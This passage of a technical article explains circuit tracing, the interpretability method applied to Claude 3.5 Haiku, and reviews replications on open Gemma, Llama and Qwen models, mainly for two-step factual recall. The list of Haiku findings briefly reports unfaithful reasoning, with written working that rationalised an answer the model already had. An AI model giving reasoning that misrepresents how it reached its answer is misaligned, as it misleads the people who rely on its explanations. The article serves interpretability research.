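# Replicating the Claude 3.5 Haiku circuit findings on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models

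## How circuit tracing works, what it found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the open tools

Circuit tracing is a method for describing the internal steps a language model takes to get from a particular prompt to the next word of its answer. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's computations in terms people can understand. Anthropic published the method in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique, mostly with examples from a small experimental model of 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model, released in October 2024.

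Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiments on Haiku, because the company does not publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Outside groups have tried the same or similar prompts on models with downloadable weights, mostly small members of three families: Gemma from Google, Llama from Meta and Qwen from Alibaba. Model names include the size in parameters (another word for weights), so Gemma 2 2B has about two billion. Anthropic has not disclosed Haiku's size. When a small open model appears to lack something that Haiku has, the model may work differently, or the tools for reading it may be coarser than Anthropic's. Telling which is the case requires some knowledge of how the method works and where it fails.

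### Inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, punctuation marks and special characters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model writes a whole poem one token at a time. An ordinary circuit trace explains one of these predictions.

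Inside the model, each token position has its own vector, a list of a thousand or more numbers. The vector starts as an embedding, which depends only on the token at that position. It then passes through the model's layers (Llama 3.2 1B has 16), and each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

Each layer has two main parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. Each of a layer's several attention heads computes how much weight a position should give to itself and to every earlier position. These weights form the attention pattern, and the head copies information across in proportion to them. The MLP consists of neurons and works within one position at a time. Roughly, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, applies a nonlinear function, and adds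 the result to the residual stream in a fixed direction. Normalisation steps in between divide the vector by a measure of its size to keep the numbers in a workable range. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit compared with the others, the more probable the token.

### Features and transcoders

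Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that the same neuron becomes active for many unrelated things. This makes neurons hard to use as units of explanation, even though anyone with the weights can read off a neuron's activation, the value it takes on a given prompt. The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them.

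Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to find features. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. In early layers, many features respond to a single word, such as "digital" in a certain spelling. In late layers, many raise the probability of a particular next token, and Ameisen and colleagues call these "say X" features. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract. To label a feature, a person or another language model reads the text excerpts where it is most active and looks at the tokens the feature promotes.

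The auxiliary network in circuit tracing is a transcoder, which imitates an MLP layer while using only a few active features at a time. Write $x^{\ell}$ for the vector that the MLP in layer $\ell$ reads at some position, and $y^{\ell}$ for what the MLP puts out. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) computes

$$a^{\ell} = f\left(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{enc}^{\ell}\right)$$

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{dec}^{\ell}\, a^{\ell} + b_{dec}^{\ell}$$

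The first line is the encoder. Each row of $W_{enc}$ belongs to one feature and measures how strongly the input points in that feature's direction. The function $f$ then sets most of the results to zero. ReLU zeroes negative values, JumpReLU zeroes values below a learned threshold, and Top-K zeroes all but the K largest. The result is $a^{\ell}$, the list of feature activations. In the second line, the decoder multiplies each active feature's output direction by its activation and adds these up to give $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, the approximation of the MLP's output. Training reduces the squared difference between $y^{\ell}$ and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$, usually with a penalty for using many features at once. The number of features, or width, is much larger than the number of entries in $x^{\ell}$, often 32 times as large or more (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025, *circuit-tracer*).

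Anthropic's own work on Haiku used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Its encoder has the same form, but a feature that reads at one layer contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a^{k}$$

CLTs are meant to describe a model's computation with fewer features. The same concept often appears in many layers, and PLTs use a new feature for it in each one, whereas a CLT can use a single feature throughout. However, a CLT needs a separate decoder for every pair of reading and writing layers. For the 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B, that makes 136 decoder matrices, compared with 16 for a set of PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 30 million features for Haiku. The largest had an average of 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model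 had 10 million features and did better on both measures, with an average of 88 active features and an error of about 11.5%.

A later variant, the skip transcoder, adds a linear term $W_{skip}\,x$ to the decoder's output. Part of what an MLP does is close to linear, and this term can capture that part so the features don't have to. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes transcoders trained with and without the term for Google's Gemma 3 models.

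### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Circuit tracing produces an attribution graph, which shows for one prompt how strongly input tokens and features directly affect later features and the output. Ameisen and colleagues introduce it with a prompt naming an invented organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". The 18-layer model completed the acronym with "DAG".

**Replacing the MLPs.** The first step is to replace every MLP layer with the transcoder that imitates it, leaving attention unchanged. The result is called the replacement model. When it runs on its own, it drifts from the original because a small error in one layer changes the input to the next. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model (not Haiku), the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in about half of cases. The test used ordinary text on which the original model was right but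 less than 80% confident, to exclude trivial predictions.

To match the original model more closely, the researchers build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation divisors, and keep both fixed in the replacement. They also correct each imitated MLP output by adding back the transcoder's error on that prompt. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the construction guarantees this match, it isn't evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

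**Computing direct effects.** Freezing has a second purpose. With attention patterns and divisors fixed, everything that lies between an earlier feature $s$ and a later feature $t$ is linear, apart from what passes through other features. The direct effect of $s$ on $t$ is then a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

$$w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{dec,\,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{enc,\,t}^{\ell_t}$$

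Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source feature, and $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers at which the two features read. The decoder vector is what the source writes at layer $\ell$, the matrix $J$ carries this forward through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, and the encoder vector measures how much of it the target picks up. With PLTs the sum over $\ell$ has only one term. The target's value before $f$ is applied is the sum of all its incoming edges, and $f$ then determines whether the feature becomes active. For example, a source with activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 2, and if the only other source contributes −0.5, the value before $f$ is 1.5. One backward pass through the model yields all the edges into a given target.

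**Adding error nodes.** The corrections from the second step enter the graph as error nodes. Each one represents the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, and nobody can label it. The other nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs.

**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of all edges and rescale them so that the inputs of each node add up to 1. If $M$ is the resulting table of edges, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

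$$B = M + M^2 + M^3 + \cdots = (I - M)^{-1} - I$$

They then discard the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. The default setting typically removes 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. For another acronym prompt, the default left 55 nodes and a more cautious threshold left 236.

The same table gives the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to input tokens rather than to error nodes. A score of 1 would mean that none of the influence comes from error nodes. On one example prompt, the graph scored 0.61 with a 10-million-feature CLT and 0.37 with PLTs of the same total size.

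**Grouping into supernodes.** The remaining features include many near-duplicates. In the acronym prompt, three features were active on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context. Since only the initial letter mattered and all three fed the same later features, the researchers merged them into one supernode, a group of features that an analyst treats as a single step. They do this grouping by hand; none of the automatic clustering methods they tried covered all the groupings they needed.

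The three main paths in the finished diagram for "DAG" start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", pass through features for saying the right letter in the right place, and meet in a "say DAG" feature. The word "National" has almost no influence in the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly on the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

**Testing by intervention.** The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a feature's activation in the original model and observe how later features and the output change. Ablation sets the activation to zero or to an average, and steering raises or reverses it. In the acronym example, they reversed whole supernodes by giving each feature the negative of its normal value. Reversing "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA_"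 features, as expected from the graph.

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so an experimenter who intervenes on one has to choose a range of layers in which to change it. Ameisen and colleagues usually tried several ranges and took the one with the largest effect. Within the range they hold everything else fixed, a procedure they call constrained patching. Some effects within that range match the graph automatically, so they don't help validate it. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

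### Limits of the method

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes chosen from that quarter. They call these cases existence proofs, meaning that each shows a mechanism operating on one prompt but doesn't guarantee that it operates on others. A group that tries a published Haiku prompt on Gemma is therefore comparing a selected success with a first attempt, so some failures are to be expected even if the two models work alike.

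Attention is the largest gap in these graphs. A graph shows what information moved from one position to another, but not why the model moved it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that an attention head found it by looking for a word that had followed "Aunt" before. Graphs of multiple-choice questions fail in a similar way, because the model chooses the correct option largely through attention.

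Error nodes can also hide a computation altogether. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Decode had the same problem with open models. In a joint post of August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases error nodes are so common that the important circuits cannot be traced.

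Graphs also contain only active features, so they miss cases in which the output depends on a feature staying inactive. Features can be narrower than human concepts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. Labels can be wrong even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature on every input. The team at first thought one feature represented sums ending in 5, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Because each graph covers one prompt, it can show how a model adds two particular numbers but not the general procedure for addition.

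Ameisen and colleagues measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph and the effect of ablating the earlier feature had a rank correlation of 0.72, which is good but far from perfect. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. There is therefore more reason to doubt a long chain of steps than a short one, unless an intervention confirms it in the output.

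### What Anthropic found in Haiku

With these tools Anthropic's researchers examined a range of behaviours. Their main findings on Haiku, with one line for each, are as follows.

- **Two-step recall:** asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku activates features for Texas on the way to "Austin", alongside a more direct route.
- **Languages:** features for the concept to express are separate from features for the language of the answer, and different languages share many of the former.
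- **Addition:** one pathway works out the last digit of the sum while others estimate its rough size, and the results combine.
- **Rhyme:** features for possible rhyme words are active at the line break, before the second line begins, and influence the words leading up to the rhyme.
- **Hallucination:** features for declining to answer are suppressed when features for a known person or thing become active.
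- **Refusal:** general features for harmful requests draw on features for many specific kinds of harm.
- **Unfaithful reasoning:** in one example, Haiku's written working was a rationalisation of an answer it already had.

The rhyme finding combines two claims, forward planning and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also shapes the words that come before the planned word so that they fit it. The planning position is the token at which the model represents the planned word before writing it. In Haiku's poems, this is the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They could not tell whether Haiku had not planned in the other poems or the CLT lacked the features.

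### The open tools

On 29 May 2025, two months after the papers, Anthropic released an open version of the method as a library called circuit-tracer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) names Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, then in the Anthropic Fellows programme, as its developers. Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, lead figures in the original research, mentored them. Replications by the library's developers are useful checks on the method, but because of these ties they are not fully independent of Anthropic.

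The circuit-tracer library computes attribution graphs, displays them for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions. It does not train transcoders, so the user has to supply or download them. Given a prompt, it traces backwards from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if those already make up 95% of the probability. The user sets how much of the total influence the pruned graph should keep. To intervene, the user chooses a layer, a token position and a feature and sets a new value, and the model then predicts one token or continues the text with that change applied. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. Gemma 2 2B also runs on the free tier of Google Colab, an online notebook service.

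At its release, the library supported two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B (misnamed "Llama-3.1-1B" in the joint post). In January 2026, a new version removed the restriction to certain model architectures. According to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026), the new version can trace any model in the widely used Transformers library once the user has written a short mapping. In practice, the limit is now which models have transcoders.

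EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote Attribute, an implementation independent of circuit-tracer. Attribute supports CLTs, and EleutherAI also maintains code for training them. Having two implementations reduces the risk that a result comes from a programming error, but both follow the same published method and share its limitations.

People who do not program can use Neuronpedia, a website run by Decode Research for exploring the insides of models. It computes graphs on request, provides machine-written labels for features, and lets users save and share graphs and steer models. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs by August 2025. The graph for the Dallas prompt on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* page uses Gemma 2 2B with PLTs of about 16,000 features per layer. Many informal observations about open models probably come from this relatively coarse set. The site has since added Qwen3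 4B and Gemma 3.

In April 2026 the site also added graphs for Qwen3 1.7B that partly close the gap around attention. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how the research group OpenMOSS extended the replacement model with a second kind of feature that stands in for attention. For each of these features, the site lists which pairs of other features led the model to attend from one position to another.

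### Which open models have transcoders

The table below lists the transcoders available for circuit tracing in the three model families. The Gemma 2, Llama and Qwen3 rows come from the *circuit-tracer* library's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The figure of 98,000 features per layer comes from Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*. The Gemma 3 rows come from McDougall and colleagues, whose collection Google DeepMind (2025) announced on 19 December 2025. Where the sources give only a total, the number per layer is that total divided by the number of layers.

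| Model | Type | Width (number of features) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | PLT | 16k per layer |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 426k in total, about 16k per layer |
| Gemma 2 2B | CLT | 2.5M in total, 98k per layer |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | PLT, with or without skip term | 16k or 256k per layer |
| Gemma 3 270M and 1B | CLT, with or without skip term | 256k or 512k |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B | PLT, with or without skip term | 16k or 256k per layer |
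| Llama 3.2 1B | PLT | not listed |
| Llama 3.2 1B | CLT | 524k in total, about 33k per layer |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | PLT | not listed |

Every Gemma 3 set has one version for the base model and one for the chat-trained model. For attribution graphs, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends the PLTs with a skip term and suggests the smaller width if compute is a concern.

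No model above 2 billion parameters in the table has a CLT, the type of transcoder Anthropic used on Haiku. Of the table's CLTs with known feature counts, the largest has about a twelfth as many features as Haiku's. To trace a larger Gemma or Qwen model, a group has to use PLTs or train its own CLT. Training one has become easier for small models. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B with 65,536 features per layer in 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs. In April 2026, circuit-tracer added support for a set of Top-K PLTs from Meta.

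The newest model generations have less open tool support for circuit tracing. Alibaba's Qwen Scope, released in May 2026, includes features for Qwen3.5 27B, but Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* page lists them as residual stream features. These describe what the model represents at a given layer rather than imitating its MLPs, so they cannot serve as the replacement layers that circuit tracing needs. Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, lists posts through October 2026, but none after April has a title about circuit tracing. Most of the later posts cover other methods of interpreting models.

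### Four questions for every replication

"Replication" can mean anything from a similar-looking graph to a full set of matching interventions. Four questions help establish what a study has reproduced.

1. **Can the model do the task?** If a small model cannot find a rhyme or add two numbers, the absence of Haiku's features says nothing about how a capable model of that size would go about it.
2. **Do similar features appear?** A positive answer depends on someone's labels, and a negative one may only mean that the transcoder was too narrow to contain the feature.
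3. **Do interventions on them act as predicted?** Features can be present and active without the output depending on them. The strength of the intervention matters as well, since a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model writes.
4. **Do they act at the same place in the prompt?** Haiku's rhyme features had their effect at the line break. A model that settles on the rhyme only at the end of the line may write the same couplet, but it has not planned it.

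## Two-step factual recall in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A language model might reach this answer internally in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. Several groups have looked for the Texas step in open models, using this prompt and others with the same structure.

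### The original result in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in Haiku. In their graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features.

To test this chain, the researchers suppressed one group of features at a time. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they could not adjust them to fit the outcome. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely changed the "say a capital" features, and Haiku then named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

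They also traced the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, although the features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly.

### The same swap in Gemma 2 2B

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B with the 2.5-million-feature CLT. They labelled the features in the Dallas graph by hand and found a Texas supernode. The Oakland graph contained a matching one for California. On the Dallas prompt, they multiplied the activations of the Texas features at the "Dallas" token by −4. They set the California features to 10 times their original value, presumably their value on the Oakland prompt, since they would be close to zero on the Dallas prompt. They made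 these changes in layers 16 to 21, late enough for all the altered features to have an effect.

The published probabilities are for a reworded prompt, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". The table shows the five most likely next tokens before and after the swap.

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 0.441 | 0.087 |
| Sacramento | not in top five | 0.303 |
| San | not in top five | 0.112 |
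| not | 0.077 | 0.077 |
| the | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| Texas | 0.041 | not in top five |
| Fort | 0.036 | not in top five |

Gemma's result closely matches Haiku's. Gemma can do the task, although it gives "Austin" a probability below 50%. It has similar features, and swapping them changes the answer in the same way. But the published result covers only one pair of states, in one direction and at one strength, and Hanna and colleagues report no comparison with equally strong changes to unrelated features. The missing comparison matters somewhat less here because few changes that displace "Austin" would make "Sacramento" the answer.

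### How much of the answer goes through Texas

In their joint post of August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues report that Gemma's graph also has a shortcut, with paths directly from Dallas to Austin in addition to the Texas step. The swap shows that the Texas step can control the answer, but not how much the answer normally depends on it.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the logit for "Austin" is the sum of a contribution $t$ from the Texas features and a contribution $d$ from the shortcut, and that the California features contribute $c$ to "Sacramento" at their normal strength. The swap changes the two logits as follows:

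$$\text{Austin: } t + d \;\rightarrow\; -4t + d \qquad\qquad \text{Sacramento: } 0 \;\rightarrow\; 10c$$

With $t = 1$, $d = 3$ and $c = 1$, the shortcut supplies three quarters of the support for "Austin". The swap still succeeds, because "Austin" falls from 4 to −1 and "Sacramento" rises to 10. It would also succeed if the shortcut supplied only one quarter. Multiplying by −4 makes the Texas features count against "Austin", and multiplying by 10 makes the California features far stronger than a state's features normally are.

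Setting the Texas features to zero would be a better measure. In the example, "Austin" would then fall only from 4 to 3. But any information about Texas in the error nodes would remain and look like part of the shortcut.

Results from a newer and larger model, Gemma 3 4B, illustrate the difficulty. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, read and edited its residual stream directly, without transcoders. They used a lens, a tool that converts the vector at any layer and position into a ranking of words. Their main one, the Jacobian lens, takes account of how the later layers change the output on average. It also supplies a direction $\hat{d}$ for each word, which allows a swap inside a single vector $h$:

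$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{d}_{Texas})\,\hat{d}_{Texas} + 4\,|h \cdot \hat{d}_{Texas}|\,\hat{d}_{California}$$

The edit removes the part of the vector that points towards Texas and adds four times as much in the direction of California. At the "Dallas" token in layer 21 of 34, this changed the answer from "Austin" (92%) to "Sacramento" (89%). Zahedi and colleagues then tested the swap on 40 pairs of US cities, using only prompts that Gemma answered correctly. It produced the new state's capital in 92% of pairs, while random edits never did. Swapping the city direction instead (Dallas for Oakland) worked in only 65% of pairs, so the computation after this point depends more on the state than on the city's name.

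They also tried prompts about cities and countries around the world. On the US prompts, the lens usually showed the state at the final token some layers before the capital, as two-step recall would predict. On the world prompts, the capital appeared no later than the country in 77% of cases, which looks more like a memorised link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country worked in 98% of pairs. The lens shows only what can be decoded from a vector, so the order of appearance does not prove that the model used a shortcut. But the result fits the arithmetic above, where a swap succeeds whether or not the model normally relies mainly on the intermediate step.

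The position of the edit matters too. From layer 23, "Texas" is also readable at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Swapping it there gave the new capital in at most 8% of US pairs, and on the Dallas prompt it made the model answer "California". By that stage, Gemma has apparently already used the state at the city token to look up the capital. Without the edit, an analyst could easily mistake "Texas" at the last token for the step that produces "Austin".

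### Llama 3.1 8B, traced through its neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the same steps in the chat-trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. This removes the need for error nodes, because no transcoders replace the MLPs, but neurons are harder to label.

Their method, RelP, gives each neuron a score for its contribution to the output:

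$$R_v = a_v\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here $a_v$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the sum of the logits of the five most likely next tokens. As in circuit tracing, the researchers keep attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed when they compute the derivative. The neurons need a further adjustment. In Llama, a neuron's activation is the product of two weighted sums of its input $x$ and a nonlinear factor between 0 and 1. With that factor fixed at its value $s$ for the prompt, the activation is

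$$h = s\,(w_g \cdot x)(w_u \cdot x)$$

Because $x$ appears twice, multiplying the input by the gradient gives $2h$ instead of $h$. The total score would otherwise double every time a path passed through an MLP, so RelP halves the gradient at each MLP. The calculation takes one backward pass.

Arora and colleagues first checked the method on subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are". In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they could keep about 200 neurons, replace the activations of all the others with averages, and still reproduce the model's preference almost completely. They then wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the style of the Dallas prompt, adapted to a chat model. They kept neurons whose score was at least 0.5% of $m$ and manually excluded 12 neurons from all the graphs.

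The Dallas question left 257 neurons. From these they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work, and sorted them into six groups that match Anthropic's categories for Haiku:

- **Capital:** six neurons
- **State:** six neurons
- **Dallas:** two neurons
- **Texas:** two neurons
- **Say a capital:** four neurons
- **Say Austin:** three neurons

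Some of the labels are imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, so the group might already partly represent the state. One of the "say Austin" neurons promotes words ending in "un".

Arora and colleagues tested each group by multiplying its activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and in the expected way. For example, suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states. Scaling the "state" group may have failed because other neurons do the same job, or because the word "state" matters little once the model has read "Dallas" and "capital". These tests correspond to Anthropic's suppression experiments. They support a Texas step in Llama but are weaker evidence than a swap, which should produce one particular new answer.

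Arora and colleagues also tested a single neuron across the whole set of questions. Neuron 8079 in layer 23 had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, and it is described as activating on the word "is" in sentences about state capitals. They varied its activation between zero and twice the normal value. For most questions, this switched Llama's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". They take this as evidence that the model maps states to capitals in a separate internal step.

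For this to happen, the state's name must already be a likely answer, but a model using a shortcut could also have "Texas" as its second choice, simply because the question asks about a state and names a Texan city. "Texas" was among Gemma 2 2B's five most likely answers before any intervention. Gemma 3 4B often made the same substitution without any intervention, and most of its errors in Zahedi and colleagues' test named the state or country instead of the capital.

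### From one prompt to thousands of swaps

Labelling a graph by hand can take an hour or two, which is one reason the first replications covered so few prompts. Two later studies of Gemma 2 2B automated the labelling.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into supernodes, at about five cents per graph. The study used PLTs and 100 two-step questions, half with a US state as the intermediate step and half with a country. This method found a supernode for the correct state or country in 97 graphs. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the one remaining pruned graph didn't contain any.

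Setting the supernode to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling it raised the probability, whether or not Gemma had originally answered the question correctly. These interventions are much milder than −4 and 10, so they are better evidence that Gemma normally uses the intermediate step. However, the labelling was not blind, because GPT-5 mini was given the question and Gemma's likely answers and instructed to preserve intermediate reasoning steps.

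Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, label features by how they behave on new prompts. For each graph, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program records the word on which each feature is most active and uses fixed rules to label the feature from the results. It labelled one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the probes, the feature was most active on "is", "the" or "as", whichever came just before "capital". In the Dallas prompt the same feature was most active on "is", so that prompt alone could not rule out a simple detector for that word. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

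On the Dallas graph from the 2.5-million-feature CLT, probe prompting grouped 458 of 1,182 features into eight supernodes. Their replacement score, which counts only influence that passes through the grouped features, was 0.53. Their completeness was 0.83, meaning the share of incoming influence on the graph's nodes that comes from grouped features, with more weight for the nodes that matter most to the output. A public graph labelled by hand scored 0.30 for replacement and 0.70 for completeness, but it grouped only 21 features. Both scores tend to rise as the groups cover more of the graph, so the difference between the two graphs reflects coverage more than the accuracy of the labels.

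The swaps are a better test. Birardi and Paulo took one city from each of the 50 states and tried all 2,450 ordered pairs. They suppressed features for the original city, state or capital and amplified those for the new one. Unlike Hanna and colleagues, they let the attention patterns respond to the change. They counted a swap as a success if the first token of the new capital appeared in the text Gemma then generated.

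| Features changed | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| City | 8.3% |
| State | 24.1% |
| Capital | 19.8% |
| State and capital | 43.6% |
| City, state and capital | 31.5% |
| Best combination for each pair | 69.8% |
| Best combination, with a search over strengths | 72.8% |
| Random features, with a search over strengths | 0.7% |
| Features with the most influence in the graph, with a search over strengths | 4.2% |

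The 72.8% figure depends heavily on choosing the best combination of features for each pair after seeing the results. Many of the chosen combinations also include features for the capital, and amplifying "Say (Sacramento)" promotes the answer without a California step. The row for state features alone is the fairest test of that step. Its 24.1% is modest but far above the random control, even though the control used the search. The 24.1% may be too low, since this row uses a fixed multiplier of 20 and most successes in the search came at around 2 or 7.

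The criterion for success is lenient too. Even with the best combination, only 35% of pairs switched cleanly at the first token, meaning that the new capital's logit rose, the old one's fell, and the new one ended up higher. Some failures were partly right, such as a swap from Vermont to Kansas that produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas that is not its capital.

Part of the gap between these results and the 92% for Gemma 3 4B comes from the choice of prompts. Zahedi and colleagues kept only the prompts that their model answered correctly, 25 of 46 for the US. Birardi and Paulo kept all 50 states, including Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont and Alaska, whose capitals Gemma 2 2B often fails to name even without an intervention. Swaps towards those states rarely worked.

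### How far one template goes

In Gemma 2 2B, an intermediate representation is nearly always present and affects the answer across the about 100 states and countries tested. The evidence for Llama 3.1 8B is limited to one fully examined question and one neuron tested on 50 questions.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from sentences of the form "the capital of the state containing X" or the equivalent for countries. None of these studies systematically varied the wording while keeping the facts the same. Small changes in wording may matter, because Gemma 2 2B gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441 on Hanna and colleagues' reworded prompt and 0.301 on Birardi and Paulo's version, which keeps the usual order.

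Results for other kinds of fact are mixed. Birardi and Paulo applied their method unchanged to three more two-step tasks, again choosing the best combination for each pair. Swaps succeeded in 78% of pairs when the task was to name the author of a character's book, 42% for the founder of the company that makes a product, and 19% for the first name of a painting's artist. For books, changing only the book features was enough in 63% of pairs, so the intermediate step matters even more there than in the capitals task. For paintings, changing only the painter features worked in 1% of pairs, no better than changing random features. Gemma may recall painters in another way, or the CLT may lack suitable features. A first name such as "Claude" is also a difficult target because it has many associations besides one painter. These results support the view that Gemma 2 2B recalls some well-known facts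 in two steps, but they don't show that this is its general method.

### How much hand selection matters

Birardi and Paulo compared human and automatic labels on the Dallas graph by using each set of Texas features as the target for swaps from the other 49 states. Swaps succeeded for 40 states with the automatic labels and 38 with the human labels. None succeeded when they shuffled the human labels among the same features, and 6 did when they chose 100 features purely by their influence in the graph. The labels therefore carry information about what the features do, and a person doesn't have to supply them. The human selection used far fewer features, though, amplifying an average of 4 per swap compared with about 97 for the automatic one.

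Selecting neurons by hand has a larger effect on how tidy the mechanism looks. Arora and colleagues' diagram for Llama contains 23 of the 257 neurons that passed their threshold (9%), and they chose the ones whose descriptions made sense. *ADAG* (2026), a follow-up by the same four researchers, groups neurons automatically. In its Austin example, steering most of the listed groups left the probability of "Austin" above 99%. Steering a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" did displace the answer, but the most likely replacement was a formatting mark, not another capital.

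## Shared and language-specific features in small models

The capital-city prompts were in English. A model that can answer the same question in French or Chinese might use a separate mechanism for each language, or it might work out the answer in a form common to all of them and determine the output language separately. Anthropic's researchers found that Haiku mostly does the second, and later studies have found parts of the same design in small open models.

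### Opposites in Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the unfinished sentence 'The opposite of "small" is "' in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs were very similar. In each, features for smallness and for opposites lead to features for largeness, and all of these respond to text in many languages. Other features track the language of the prompt, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. These activate features for a word in that language, such as the Chinese word for "big".

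The groups the researchers labelled multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning. The features with the most influence on the answer therefore varied more between prompts than the active features did.

The graphs also leave out an important link. The features for opposites seem to work by changing where attention heads attend, and the method takes attention as given. The case for this mechanism therefore depends heavily on three swaps:

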